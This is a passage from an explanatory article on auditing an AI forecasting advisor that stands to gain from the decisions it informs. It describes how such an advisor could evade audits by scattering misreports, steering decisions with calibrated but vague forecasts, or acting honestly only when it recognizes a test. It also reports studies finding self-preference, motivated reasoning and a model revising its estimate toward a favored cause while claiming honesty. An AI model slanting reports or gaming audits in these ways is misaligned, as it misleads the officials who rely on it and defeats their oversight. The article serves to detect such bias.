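An advisor can be biased even if its forecasts show no cluster. An advisor without access to the threshold may raise all of its forecasts by the same amount, which leaves no gap, and one with access can scatter its false reports between 0.60 and 0.66 to evade this test. But if the city has raised its threshold to 0.70 to offset a known stake, it should expect a harmless cluster there.

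### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both the signed-error test and the follow-up to a cluster need recorded outcomes, and the city's own decisions can prevent the most important ones from being recorded. Suppose the river has no gauge and the city learns of floods only from stallholders. When the market is closed, nobody reports whether the site flooded. The advisor's exaggerated forecasts led the city to close the market, so they have no recorded outcomes. The auditor can check only the honest forecasts, and the advisor appears perfectly calibrated.

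Missing outcomes can also make an advisor without a stake look biased. *Naive calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2026) models a decision maker who corrects each new estimate using a record of past estimates and outcomes, but whose own actions affect which outcomes enter the record. Suppose the true risk is 0.5 every evening, but the advisor's estimates are noisy and equally often 0.4 or 0.6. The city sees outcomes only after forecasts of 0.4, and it floods on half of those evenings. If the city concludes that the advisor understates the risk by 0.1 and adds 0.1 to every forecast, it corrects the low forecasts but raises the high ones to 0.7, further from the true risk of 0.5.

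When an outcome occurred but nobody observed it, the city can inspect the site on a random sample of closed days. If it inspected only in heavy rain, it would overestimate how often the site floods. If some kinds of day are less likely to be inspected, those that are inspected should count for more. For example, a day with a 5% chance of inspection should count as twenty similar days.

Inspection can't show how an option the city rejected would have turned out, such as the barriers when it built the wall. The city can learn this only by sometimes choosing at random an option it would otherwise reject, as in Chen and colleagues' lottery. If a city protecting many small sites picked the option with the lower forecast 5% of the time, it would have to make 15,680 decisions to collect 784 outcomes for such options.

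It could learn faster by tossing a coin only in close cases, such as when the two forecasts are within 5 points of each other. If the forecasts are honest and gaps of 0 to 5 points are equally common, the worse option is on average 2.5 points less likely to give a dry winter, and the coin picks it half the time. At a site where a dry winter is worth $100,000, each toss therefore costs about $1,250. The tosses would show whether the advisor understates the options that narrowly lose, but would provide no evidence about options it ranks far behind. An advisor that knows the rule could therefore avoid a toss by pushing the wall's forecast low enough.

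### Steering with perfectly calibrated forecasts

Even a complete record of outcomes can't reveal every kind of distortion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor can design the investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best design incriminates all of the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result then has exactly a 0.5 probability of being guilty, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works and still can't do better by ignoring it.

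An advisor can use the same method. Suppose closing the market costs $50,000 instead of $60,000, so the city's threshold is 0.5, and floods come on 30% of days. To take the extreme case, the advisor always knows whether a flood is coming. Over 1,000 evenings, it could do the following:

- On all 300 evenings before a flood, it reports 0.5.
- On 300 of the 700 evenings before a dry day, it also reports 0.5.
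- On the other 400 evenings, it reports 0.

Floods follow exactly half of the forecasts of 0.5 and none of the forecasts of 0, so the advisor is perfectly calibrated. But the city closes the market on 600 days instead of 300. It pays an average of $30,000 per day, the same as if it had no advisor and never closed the market. With honest forecasts, it would pay $15,000. In general, the largest share of days on which a calibrated advisor can trigger the action is the base rate divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.6 would limit this advisor to 50%.

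The signed-error test detects nothing here, because the average error is zero whether or not closing is an option. Counting the forecasts near the threshold does raise suspicion, because 600 of them are exactly 0.5. The advisor could make the cluster less obvious by spreading these forecasts between 0.50 and 0.55, but this would lead to slightly fewer closures.

An advisor doesn't need perfect knowledge to do this. Jain and Perchet prove that an informed expert can pass a calibration test while giving one forecast to cases with different probabilities, as long as the forecast equals their average. In their example, the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. Over ten days, a forecaster who says 80% and 20% passes, and so does one who groups days of both kinds under forecasts of 60% and 40%. A forecaster who says 100% and 0% fails. The test therefore rejects forecasts that are too confident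 but not ones that are too vague.

If flood risks followed the same pattern, with 80% and 20% equally common and a threshold of 0.6, honest forecasts would close the market on half of all days. The advisor could close it on three quarters of days and stay calibrated by reporting 0.6 on every 80% evening and on half of the 20% evenings.

Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that, in the long run, an expert who must pass a calibration test can do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, but no better. The prosecutor's method relies on committing to an investigation in advance. The expert makes no such commitment, but having to pass the test has the same effect. The theorem assumes a stable pattern of outcomes, a large penalty for failing, and a test whose tolerance shrinks slowly enough for honest experts to pass.

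Raising the penalty for miscalibration doesn't solve the problem. Guo and Shmaya study a seller who is penalized in proportion to the gap between its stated probabilities and the true ones. In one of their examples, a product suits 25% of customers, and a customer will buy if the chance that it suits them is at least 50%. With no penalty, the customer ignores the seller and never buys. With a moderate penalty, the seller says "50%" half of the time, and the customer trusts this enough to buy on half of those occasions. Doubling that penalty makes the seller credible enough that the customer always buys after hearing "50%", but the seller reveals no more than before. Sales rise from nothing to a quarter of all customers and then to half, although the product suits only a quarter.

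Kartik's model of lying costs seemingly contradicts this, since larger penalties bring reports closer to the truth, but it defines lying differently. Kartik's sender must state the fact itself and is penalized for anything but the whole truth, while Guo and Shmaya's seller faces no penalty for a vague statement that is correct on average.

A proper score penalizes vagueness as well as error. If the score has a weight of 100, an advisor that knows tomorrow will be dry loses 25 points by reporting a 0.5 chance of rain, far more than it could gain from a stake of 1 in which action the city takes. The city can therefore discourage this kind of steering by rewarding accuracy, but not by only threatening to dismiss a badly calibrated advisor.

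### Measuring how much the forecasts reveal

A forecaster can even pass a calibration test without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can randomize its forecasts can become calibrated on any sequence of events. One way is to use only its record of past forecasts and outcomes. If floods have followed more than 50% of its forecasts of 0.5 but fewer than 60% of its forecasts of 0.6, it chooses randomly between the two, and either outcome tends to bring its record closer to calibration.

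*Calibeating* (2022) therefore recommends judging expertise by the whole Brier score, which is the sum of two parts:

- The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of floods that followed it.
- The *refinement score* measures how mixed the outcomes are among evenings with the same forecast. If floods followed a share a of those evenings, they contribute a(1 − a), and the score is the average over all evenings.

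Lower calibration and refinement scores are better. In the published version, Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other always says 50%. Both have a calibration score of 0, but the first has a refinement score of 0 and the second has 0.25. The table applies the same measures to the city with a threshold of 0.5.

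| Advisor's forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Days closed | City's average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 before floods, 0 before dry days | 0 | 0 | 30% | $15,000 |
| 0.5 or 0, chosen to steer the city | 0 | 0.15 | 60% | $30,000 |
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% | $30,000 |

An auditor can tell from the refinement score that the steering advisor reveals less than it could only if the auditor knows that a better score was possible. Compared with the base rate of 0.3, this advisor looks skillful. The city can get a better comparison from evenings when it isn't considering closing. If the refinement score is 0.02 on Saturdays and 0.15 on market evenings, and floods are no harder to predict on market evenings, the advisor is probably withholding something.

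The auditor can also look for information that the advisor should have used. Suppose the city takes the evenings when the advisor reported 0.5 and sorts them by the river's height. If floods followed 80% of the evenings with a high river and 20% of those with a low one, the advisor gave the same forecast for evenings that anyone could have told apart by measuring the river. A few dozen evenings would be enough to detect such a large difference. The advisor might have done this out of incompetence rather than because of a stake, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for Saturdays.

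If the only problem is that the forecasts are too high, the city can correct them itself. If floods followed 55% of the advisor's earlier forecasts of 0.62, the city can treat a new forecast of 0.62 as 0.55 and leave the market open. *Calibeating* proves that a simple procedure of this kind can bring the Brier score down to about the advisor's refinement score, whatever the sequence of forecasts and outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the corrected forecasts as gaining calibration without sacrificing the original forecaster's "expertise". But the procedure needs an outcome for every forecast, and it can't restore information that the advisor left out. For example, if floods follow half of the advisor's forecasts of 0.5, the corrected forecast is still 0.5.

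## Asking the same question with the stake changed

Audits of past forecasts need outcomes, often hundreds of them. The city can learn something sooner by asking the advisor for the same forecast twice and changing only what the advisor stands to gain. This method, called *counterfactual elicitation*, compares the two forecasts with each other, so the city doesn't need to know the outcome. It can show that a stake changes the forecast, but not which forecast is closer to the truth.

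### Three ways to change the stake

Suppose the advisor's developer sells flood barriers, and forced choices like those that Pradhan and colleagues used have confirmed that the advisor favors a sale. The city prepares one packet of evidence about tomorrow's river and varies the question in one of these ways:

- *Leave out the decision.* One version says that the city will pay the developer to put up barriers if the forecast is 0.6 or more. The other only asks for the probability of a flood.
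- *Reverse the trigger.* The first version stays the same. In the second, the city will pay the developer to lay foundations for barriers if the forecast is *below* 0.6, because the crew needs dry ground. An advisor that wants the work should give a higher forecast in the first version.
- *Change who benefits.* In both versions, a forecast of 0.6 or more leads the city to put up barriers. They come from the developer in one version and from a rival company in the other.

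Leaving out the decision is the simplest design, but it changes more than the stake, because only one version mentions a threshold and a company. Reversing the trigger avoids most of this problem. Both versions mention 0.6, so if the advisor tends to move its forecasts toward numbers in the prompt, it will move both equally. Betley and colleagues average over both versions of their giraffe question for this reason. Reversal also makes a stake easier to detect, because if the stake shifts the two forecasts by 3 points in opposite directions, they will differ by 6. But few real decisions can be reversed so neatly.

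A test can change who benefits from a choice while keeping the options the same. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them at random to four different models. An unbiased agent would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labeled as Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and answers labeled as GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent chose those two labels equally often on proofs, but favored GPT-4o on general questions. Because the labels were random, the quality of the answers can't explain these differences.

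### Separate sessions and identical evidence

The city should ask each version of the question in a new session. An advisor that sees both in one conversation can repeat its first number. The city also has to provide the same fixed packet of evidence each time, because an advisor that searches the web may find different articles. It should keep the model version and settings the same and randomize which version of the question it asks first.

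Telling the advisor to ignore its developer's interest may not be an adequate substitute for a separate session in which that interest is changed. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of instruction on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answer when it knew the person's race and gender with its answer when it did not. For GPT-4.1, the average gap was 3.85 on a logarithmic scale of odds. When they told the model to answer as if it didn't know, the gap grew to 9.24. It was still 7.25 when the conversation also contained a rewritten description without those details. A fresh copy of the model avoided this problem because it never saw the details.

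*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changed a model's apparent interest more directly, by telling it, truly or falsely, which company had made it. An instruction to be neutral did little to reduce the models' bias. In Betley and colleagues' grading experiment, asking for a fair assessment removed the bias of one agent but not the other. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it for both. The no-stake version of a question should therefore omit any mention of the stake, including in standing instructions and any memory of earlier conversations.

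### How many pairs the city needs

One pair proves little, because two runs of an honest advisor can differ by several points. For many pairs, each about a different evening, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where d is the average shift the city wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The constants are the same as in the calibration audit. If s is 8 points and d is 3 points, then n is 7.84 × 64 / 9, or about 56 pairs. Detecting a 3-point bias from outcomes would take about 2,180 forecasts near 0.5. The paired test needs so many fewer because the luck of the weather never enters it.

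The city needs fewer pairs if it chooses evenings when the advisor is likely to misreport. The advisor in the earlier calculations misreports only when it believes the probability is between 0.50 and 0.60. Its average shift over all evenings is half a point, which would take about 2,000 pairs to detect. On evenings in that range the average shift is 5 points, which would take about 20. The city can find such evenings by first asking without a stake. It should then collect new answers for the comparison, because some of the first answers will have fallen in that range by chance.

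Running each version several times and averaging the answers reduces the part of s that comes from random variation between runs, but not the part that comes from real differences between evenings. Ten runs of each version about one evening still count as one pair.

### When the new wording is evidence

The main weakness of these tests is that changing the question may give the advisor real information. If the city says it might pay for barriers tomorrow, an advisor could reasonably infer that officials have seen something worrying, and an honest forecast might rise from 0.55 to 0.57. Naming a company can have a similar effect. When Betley and colleagues asked about the AI bubble and mentioned an investment in Google, Gemini sometimes weighed Google's strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, which largely accounts for the difference in its answers.

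The city can make the wording less informative by telling the advisor, in both versions, everything officials know. In the reversed design, it can also choose the trigger by coin toss and tell the advisor that it did so, because a trigger chosen at random gives no information about the river.

Wording that adds no information can still change an answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models in 30 application areas and found that framing alone changed 5% of decisions on average, and about 20% in finance. The city therefore needs a control, such as asking the question with and without an irrelevant sentence about as long as the one mentioning the developer. If mentioning the color of the market's awnings shifts forecasts by 2 points, a 3-point shift from mentioning the developer is weak evidence of a stake.

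### Priors and motivated reasoning

Changing the label on the data should sometimes change the conclusion. A Bayesian analyst combines new evidence with a prior belief, so the same data may be enough to conclude that alcohol causes a cancer but not that a vaccine does. A motivated reasoner may reach the same two conclusions by looking harder for flaws when the result is unwelcome. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tried to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning by examining how AI agents worked as well as what they concluded.

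The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Yang first measured their beliefs by having each agent compare pairs of claims 162 times in each of three fields. The agents then analyzed artificial data that was identical except for the labels:

| Field | Question | Least plausible label | Neutral label | Most plausible label | Truth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
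| Medicine | Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Yes |
| Elections | Did fraud shift the margin by over 0.5 points? | United States | Country X | Venezuela | Yes, by about 0.9 |
| Geopolitics | Is the attacker's chance of decisive success above 0.5? | China against Taiwan | State A against State B | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, 0.58 |

The agents' beliefs matched this order, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed states lowest. Each agent could write code and choose its own methods, and Yang built the data so that different reasonable-looking choices led to different answers. Each field had ten versions of the data, and each agent analyzed every version five times under every label, for 1,800 runs in total.

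In all three fields, the agents said "yes" most often under the label they found most plausible and least often under the one they found least plausible. The gap was largest in medicine, where Claude's share of "yes" answers was 84 percentage points higher for alcohol than for vaccination, Gemini's was 70 points higher and GLM's was 88 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers hardly changed in medicine or geopolitics, but changed somewhat for elections.

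So far this could be Bayesian reasoning. To test for motivated reasoning, Yang used medical data in which a mistake could hide a real harm. An agent that adjusted only for patients' characteristics before the exposure would find the true harm, but one that also adjusted for doctor visits and medication afterwards would miss much of it. Yang then built a second data set in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistake made it look harmful. If an agent made the mistake because of its general beliefs about vaccines or alcohol, it should make it under the same label in both data sets. A motivated agent should make it whenever it leads to the welcome answer.

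Yang counted the commands each agent ran after it first carried out the correct analysis, and recorded whether it finally preferred the mistaken one. Each cell gives the result for alcohol, then for vaccination:

| Agent | Later commands, harmful exposure | Mistake preferred, harmful exposure | Later commands, harmless exposure | Mistake preferred, harmless exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1, 4.5 | 6%, 66% | 1.7, 1.5 | 0%, 0% |
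| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0, 19.2 | 0%, 8% | 17.6, 14.2 | 12%, 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9, 4.2 | 40%, 72% | 3.7, 3.2 | 20%, 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0, 5.2 | 0%, 0% | 4.8, 5.1 | 0%, 0% |

When the exposure was harmful, all four agents worked longer after the correct analysis if the exposure was labeled vaccination rather than alcohol. When it was harmless, three of them worked longer if it was labeled alcohol. Gemini and GLM also preferred the mistaken analysis more often when the label made its result welcome. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems right. Some of the reversals are tiny, such as Claude's 1.7 commands versus 1.5, and double-checking a surprising result is sensible. The stronger evidence is that GLM changed which analysis it considered correct depending on the result. The evidence was weaker for elections and geopolitics.

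Clearer instructions helped but did not solve the problem. When Yang told GLM that the question was about the total effect of the exposure, GLM's gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 points to 72. Labeling the later visits and medication as "post-exposure" reduced it to 54. GPT-5.6 Sol often applied one fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results, which suggests having an advisor commit to a method before it sees the evening's readings.

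In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the prompts from four political studies of people and found that the models did not react as people had. This may not conflict with Yang's results, because those models only had to rate policies and arguments, while Yang's agents had far more freedom in how to reach an answer.

None of Yang's agents had anything to gain from either conclusion, so the study shows the effect of beliefs, not stakes. But the same method can test for the effect of stakes. If the advisor reruns its river model more often after getting 0.55 than after getting 0.65, and this pattern flips when the city reverses the trigger, beliefs about the river can't easily explain it. Betley and colleagues saw something similar with the giraffe question. In one run where an estimate below 40 million would help the good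 cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure down to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, insisting along the way that its answer was honest.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The city can also check forecasts for contradictions, again without waiting for outcomes. For example, the probabilities of a flood and of no flood must add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such rules, including that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies.

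*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures contradictions by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the stated probabilities. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighboring ranges of a stock's return, but 0.82 to the two ranges combined. A gambler who bought a $1 bet on each range and sold one on the combination would gain about 3 cents whatever the stock did.

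These checks can expose an advisor that skews only the forecast that triggers the action. Suppose the market floods when the river reaches 3.2 meters. In separate sessions that mention no decision, the city asks for the chances that the river will reach 3.1 and 3.3 meters, and the advisor says 0.57 and 0.53. Its flood forecast should then lie between those numbers. If it says 0.62 when barriers are at stake, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, and the flood forecast differs from the others in the direction we would expect from an advisor that wants the barriers.

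Ordinary models contradict themselves so often that a single contradiction is poor evidence of distortion. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models and found that the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between them, although their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. One model became less consistent when the prompt included irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee or had savings invested in the company. Asking it about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated its contradictions. That helps a user who wants coherent numbers, but an auditor looking for distortion should ask the questions separately.

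The direction of a contradiction can also be misleading. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chances that various plans would succeed and fail. They describe fourteen of the models as optimistic, but their score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100%, so exaggerating the chance of failure raises it just as much as exaggerating the chance of success. They found that most models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. A flood forecast may therefore be too high just because the question was about a flood. Asking separately about a dry day would reveal this. If the advisor says 0.62 for a flood and 0.46 for a dry day, the second answer implies a 0.54 chance of a flood, and the city could use the average of the two, 0.58.

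A dishonest forecast can pass every consistency check. An advisor that reports 0.62 for a flood can report 0.38 for no flood and adjust its related forecasts to match. Consistency is also easy to add afterwards. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a small model to read a forecaster's probabilities and reasoning on related questions and revise them together. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Simply moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%.

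### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The tests so far compare an advisor's answers to different questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, instead make the advisor's reward depend on whether anyone reads its answer. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers every question, and a random draw then decides whether people see the answer. Usually they do, and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

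This removes the incentive to make performative predictions for the sake of the score. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's forecasts were almost perfect when they were kept hidden, but wrong when they were published. For example, if a company would have made 6 without a forecast and the network forecast 6, publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8.

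Such an answer is useful when people want to know what will happen if they do nothing, as with a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks should ideally prove false because people act on them. It also describes a version in which the answer is hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Armstrong and O'Rourke's version also requires that the oracle be unable to manipulate the automatic grader. When an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, or the first will start to predict the effects of the second one's answer.

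The design doesn't remove an outside stake, and can make its effect worse. The following calculation is for the imagined flood advisor and does not come from Armstrong and O'Rourke. Suppose the city hides 10% of forecasts, uses a score weight k of 100, and faces an advisor with a stake b of 1 in closing the market. A misreport of size d now costs the advisor an average of 0.1 × 100 × d², because the city scores only one forecast in ten. The advisor collects its stake whenever the city reads the forecast, which is 90% of the time. It gains by misreporting if

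10d² < 0.9, or d < 0.30.

The misreporting window has grown from 0.10 to 0.30, so the advisor now reports 0.60 whenever its belief is between 0.30 and 0.60. If all beliefs are equally common, this costs the city about $4,050 per evening on average, compared with $500 when it scored every forecast. Deciding without a forecast on the hidden evenings costs the city another $800 on average. Raising k to 900 would shrink the window to 0.10 again, but the advisor could then lose 900 on a single bad forecast instead of 100. Or the city could keep k at 100 and deduct the known stake whenever it reads the forecast and closes the market.

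### Reading a forecast inside the model

If the city has access to the model's internal activity, it can compare what the advisor reports with what a probe finds there. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model to predict whether its answers would be correct. The best-calibrated probe had an average calibration gap of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe corrected this overconfidence, but it was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

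Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompts, one at a time. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed the article's influence. In a second test, they added a fabricated article. Across both tests, a probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time. In the 107 cases, it did so 78.5% of the time.

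A gap between the probe and the stated forecast shows that the model's activity contains information that the forecast doesn't reflect well. It doesn't show that the model is lying, although the paper calls the probe a lie detector, because the probe was trained on which answers proved correct, not on what the model believed. This model had no stake in any decision and still had a gap, so overconfidence alone can produce one.

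The city would learn more from a *change* in the gap. If mentioning the barrier sale raised the stated forecast from 0.55 to 0.62 while the internal estimate stayed the same, that would suggest the stake affected the report more than the underlying assessment. If both rose, the stake may have biased the assessment itself, or the model may have treated the mention of a sale as evidence. Sarfati and colleagues did not vary a stake, and a probe trained on ordinary questions might become unreliable when the prompt mentions one. The city would have to check the probe against outcomes for prompts with and without the stake.

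### When the advisor recognizes the test

An advisor that can tell a test from a real decision can forecast honestly in the test and slant its forecasts for real decisions. Finding a shift in a well-controlled test is therefore stronger evidence of bias than finding no shift is of honesty. The advisor could do this without scheming, since training may have taught it to be more careful with anything that looks like an exam. When Betley and colleagues added a note saying that the giraffe question was an evaluation, the models' bias fell on average.

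The city can make its tests harder to recognize by sending them through the usual channel, with the usual wording and real evidence. Better still, it could actually change the stake by drawing lots before each forecast to decide whether the developer or a rival will supply any barriers needed the next day. It would tell the advisor the result and keep to it. Every forecast would then be part of both the test and a real decision, so the advisor would have no separate test to recognize. If the advisor forecast honestly every evening because it suspected a comparison, the city would still get the honest forecasts it wanted.

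## Comparing the advisor with independent forecasters

Changing the advisor's stake is a useful test only if the city can do so without the advisor recognizing the test. The city can also compare the advisor's forecasts with those of another forecaster who sees the same evidence about the river and gains nothing from closing the market. A persistent gap between the two suggests that the stake is affecting the advisor's answers. The city can measure this gap without waiting for outcomes, so a month of forecasts may reveal a bias that would take more than two years to detect from gauge readings.

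### Choosing a comparator

An *independent forecaster* doesn't share the advisor's stake or simply repeat its errors. The city has to check for both problems. A rival barrier company may have its own model of the river but still want the market closed. A second copy of the advisor's model, run by the city, earns nothing from barriers but is likely to share the first copy's mistakes and preferences.

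The independent forecaster could be a person, a prediction market or another AI model. People can declare their interests, but they are slow and expensive. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of *superforecasters* (people with exceptional forecasting records) can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. An AI forecaster from FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from another company's AI and 5–10% from a human superforecaster.

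A market combines many people's views, but the barrier seller can trade in it too. Another AI model is the cheapest option, though its developer may also have a stake. For example, a GPT model's answer to Betley and colleagues' question about the AI bubble might have exposed the Claude models' bias toward Anthropic, but another Claude model's answer probably would not have.

### Giving everyone the same evidence

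The advisor and the comparator should answer the same question at the same time, using the same evidence. If the comparator is a person or a model, the city can prepare a packet with the exact question, the rule for deciding whether the site flooded, the latest readings and the date. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own bots a similar packet, with a summary of recent news. The advisor should not choose what goes into the packet, because slanted evidence would push both forecasts the same way.

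The city can't send evidence privately to a market, so it would have to publish the evidence, give traders time to read it, and record the price when the advisor reports. Timing matters for every comparator, because a gap between Monday's forecast and Friday's may only reflect the week's news. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch compares forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but warns that the forecasts have different dates.

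Comparators also shouldn't see each other's answers. Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots to prevent copying. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a stricter procedure in which each AI agent first submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts, then reveals the forecasts after the deadline so that anyone can check that they match. This doesn't stop an AI model from looking up a market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices "will move when the market moves". If the city uses such a model alongside the market, it may effectively have only one comparator.

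### How accurate people and AI systems are now

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. In the latest Metaculus comparison, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, a 1-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher, such as 0.606 instead of 0.600. The bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

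Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring, teams of two to ten leading bots performed about equally well, and much larger teams did worse. The city should therefore compare the advisor with a few strong forecasters instead of averaging all those available.

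Other comparisons mostly agree. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) counted five AI agents in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, but the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says AI has not matched them in its work for clients, though it concedes the sample is small.

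### Finding a lean without waiting for outcomes

Suppose that the advisor's and the comparator's forecasts each differ from a careful reading of the evidence, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because both misread some of the same signs. The variance of the difference between their forecasts is then

10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10 = 100,

so the difference also has a standard deviation of 10 points. With the same error rates as in the earlier tests, the number of evenings needed to detect a 5-point lean is

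n = 7.84 × 10² / 5² ≈ 32.

Detecting the same lean from outcomes would take 784 evenings.

| Correlation between ordinary errors | Evenings to detect a 5-point lean | Evenings to detect a 3-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 35 |

The test is faster when the two forecasters make similar mistakes, because shared mistakes cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other, making the advisor's lean easier to see. The best comparator for detecting a stake would make exactly the same ordinary mistakes as the advisor but have no stake. If the city also wants to catch those mistakes, or to improve its forecast by averaging, it needs a comparator whose errors differ from the advisor's.

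A gap of 5 points could also come from a consistent error, such as the comparator always underestimating rain. The city can check whether the gap shrinks on Saturdays, when no forecast can close the market. With six market evenings for every Saturday, detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes about 37 Saturdays, or eight and a half months. Detecting the same change from outcomes would take more than 17 years.

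### When several AI models lean the same way

If both forecasters lean toward closing by 5 points, the average difference between their forecasts is zero and the test does not detect the lean. This could happen if customers of both companies reward cautious answers. It can also happen when neither forecaster has a stake in which action is taken.

For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had already settled. They overestimated the probability of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 points respectively. Comparing GPT-4o with Gemini would have shown an average gap of only 2 points.

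The study's main result is that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It concludes that the three models work almost like a single one. With that correlation, averaging three models reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. (The study says 1.3, but that is the limit for a very large number of models.)

However, the study measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which makes the correlation higher. Suppose two models forecast events that each have a true probability of 0.5, and their misjudgments are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both forecasts would be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors would have a correlation of 0.96.

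The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors can be roughly corrected for chance using the study's Brier scores, which were 0.084 for the human crowd on Metaculus and 0.161 to 0.183 for the models on the same questions. If all of the crowd's 0.084 was due to unavoidable chance, removing it from the models' errors lowers the correlation to about 0.5. The true figure would be higher if the crowd could have done better, and lower if the models had less information than the crowd, which is likely because their prompts contained only each question's title and background. The study compares 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would use individual people's errors on these same questions.

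Human forecasters may also share the models' leans. On questions settled before the release of ChatGPT, the crowd's average errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. On questions settled after the release, the correlation was −0.28, but with five topics and only 60 later questions, this change could easily be due to chance.

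Choosing models from different companies is therefore not enough to get independent forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions. It measured how far the forecasts differed from one another, which avoids the problem of shared outcomes but makes two models look alike when both are right. GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination of five forecasts worsened the score by 1.7 points, even though Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini worsened it by less than 0.1. The paper reports no margins of error for these differences, so their ranking is more reliable than their sizes.

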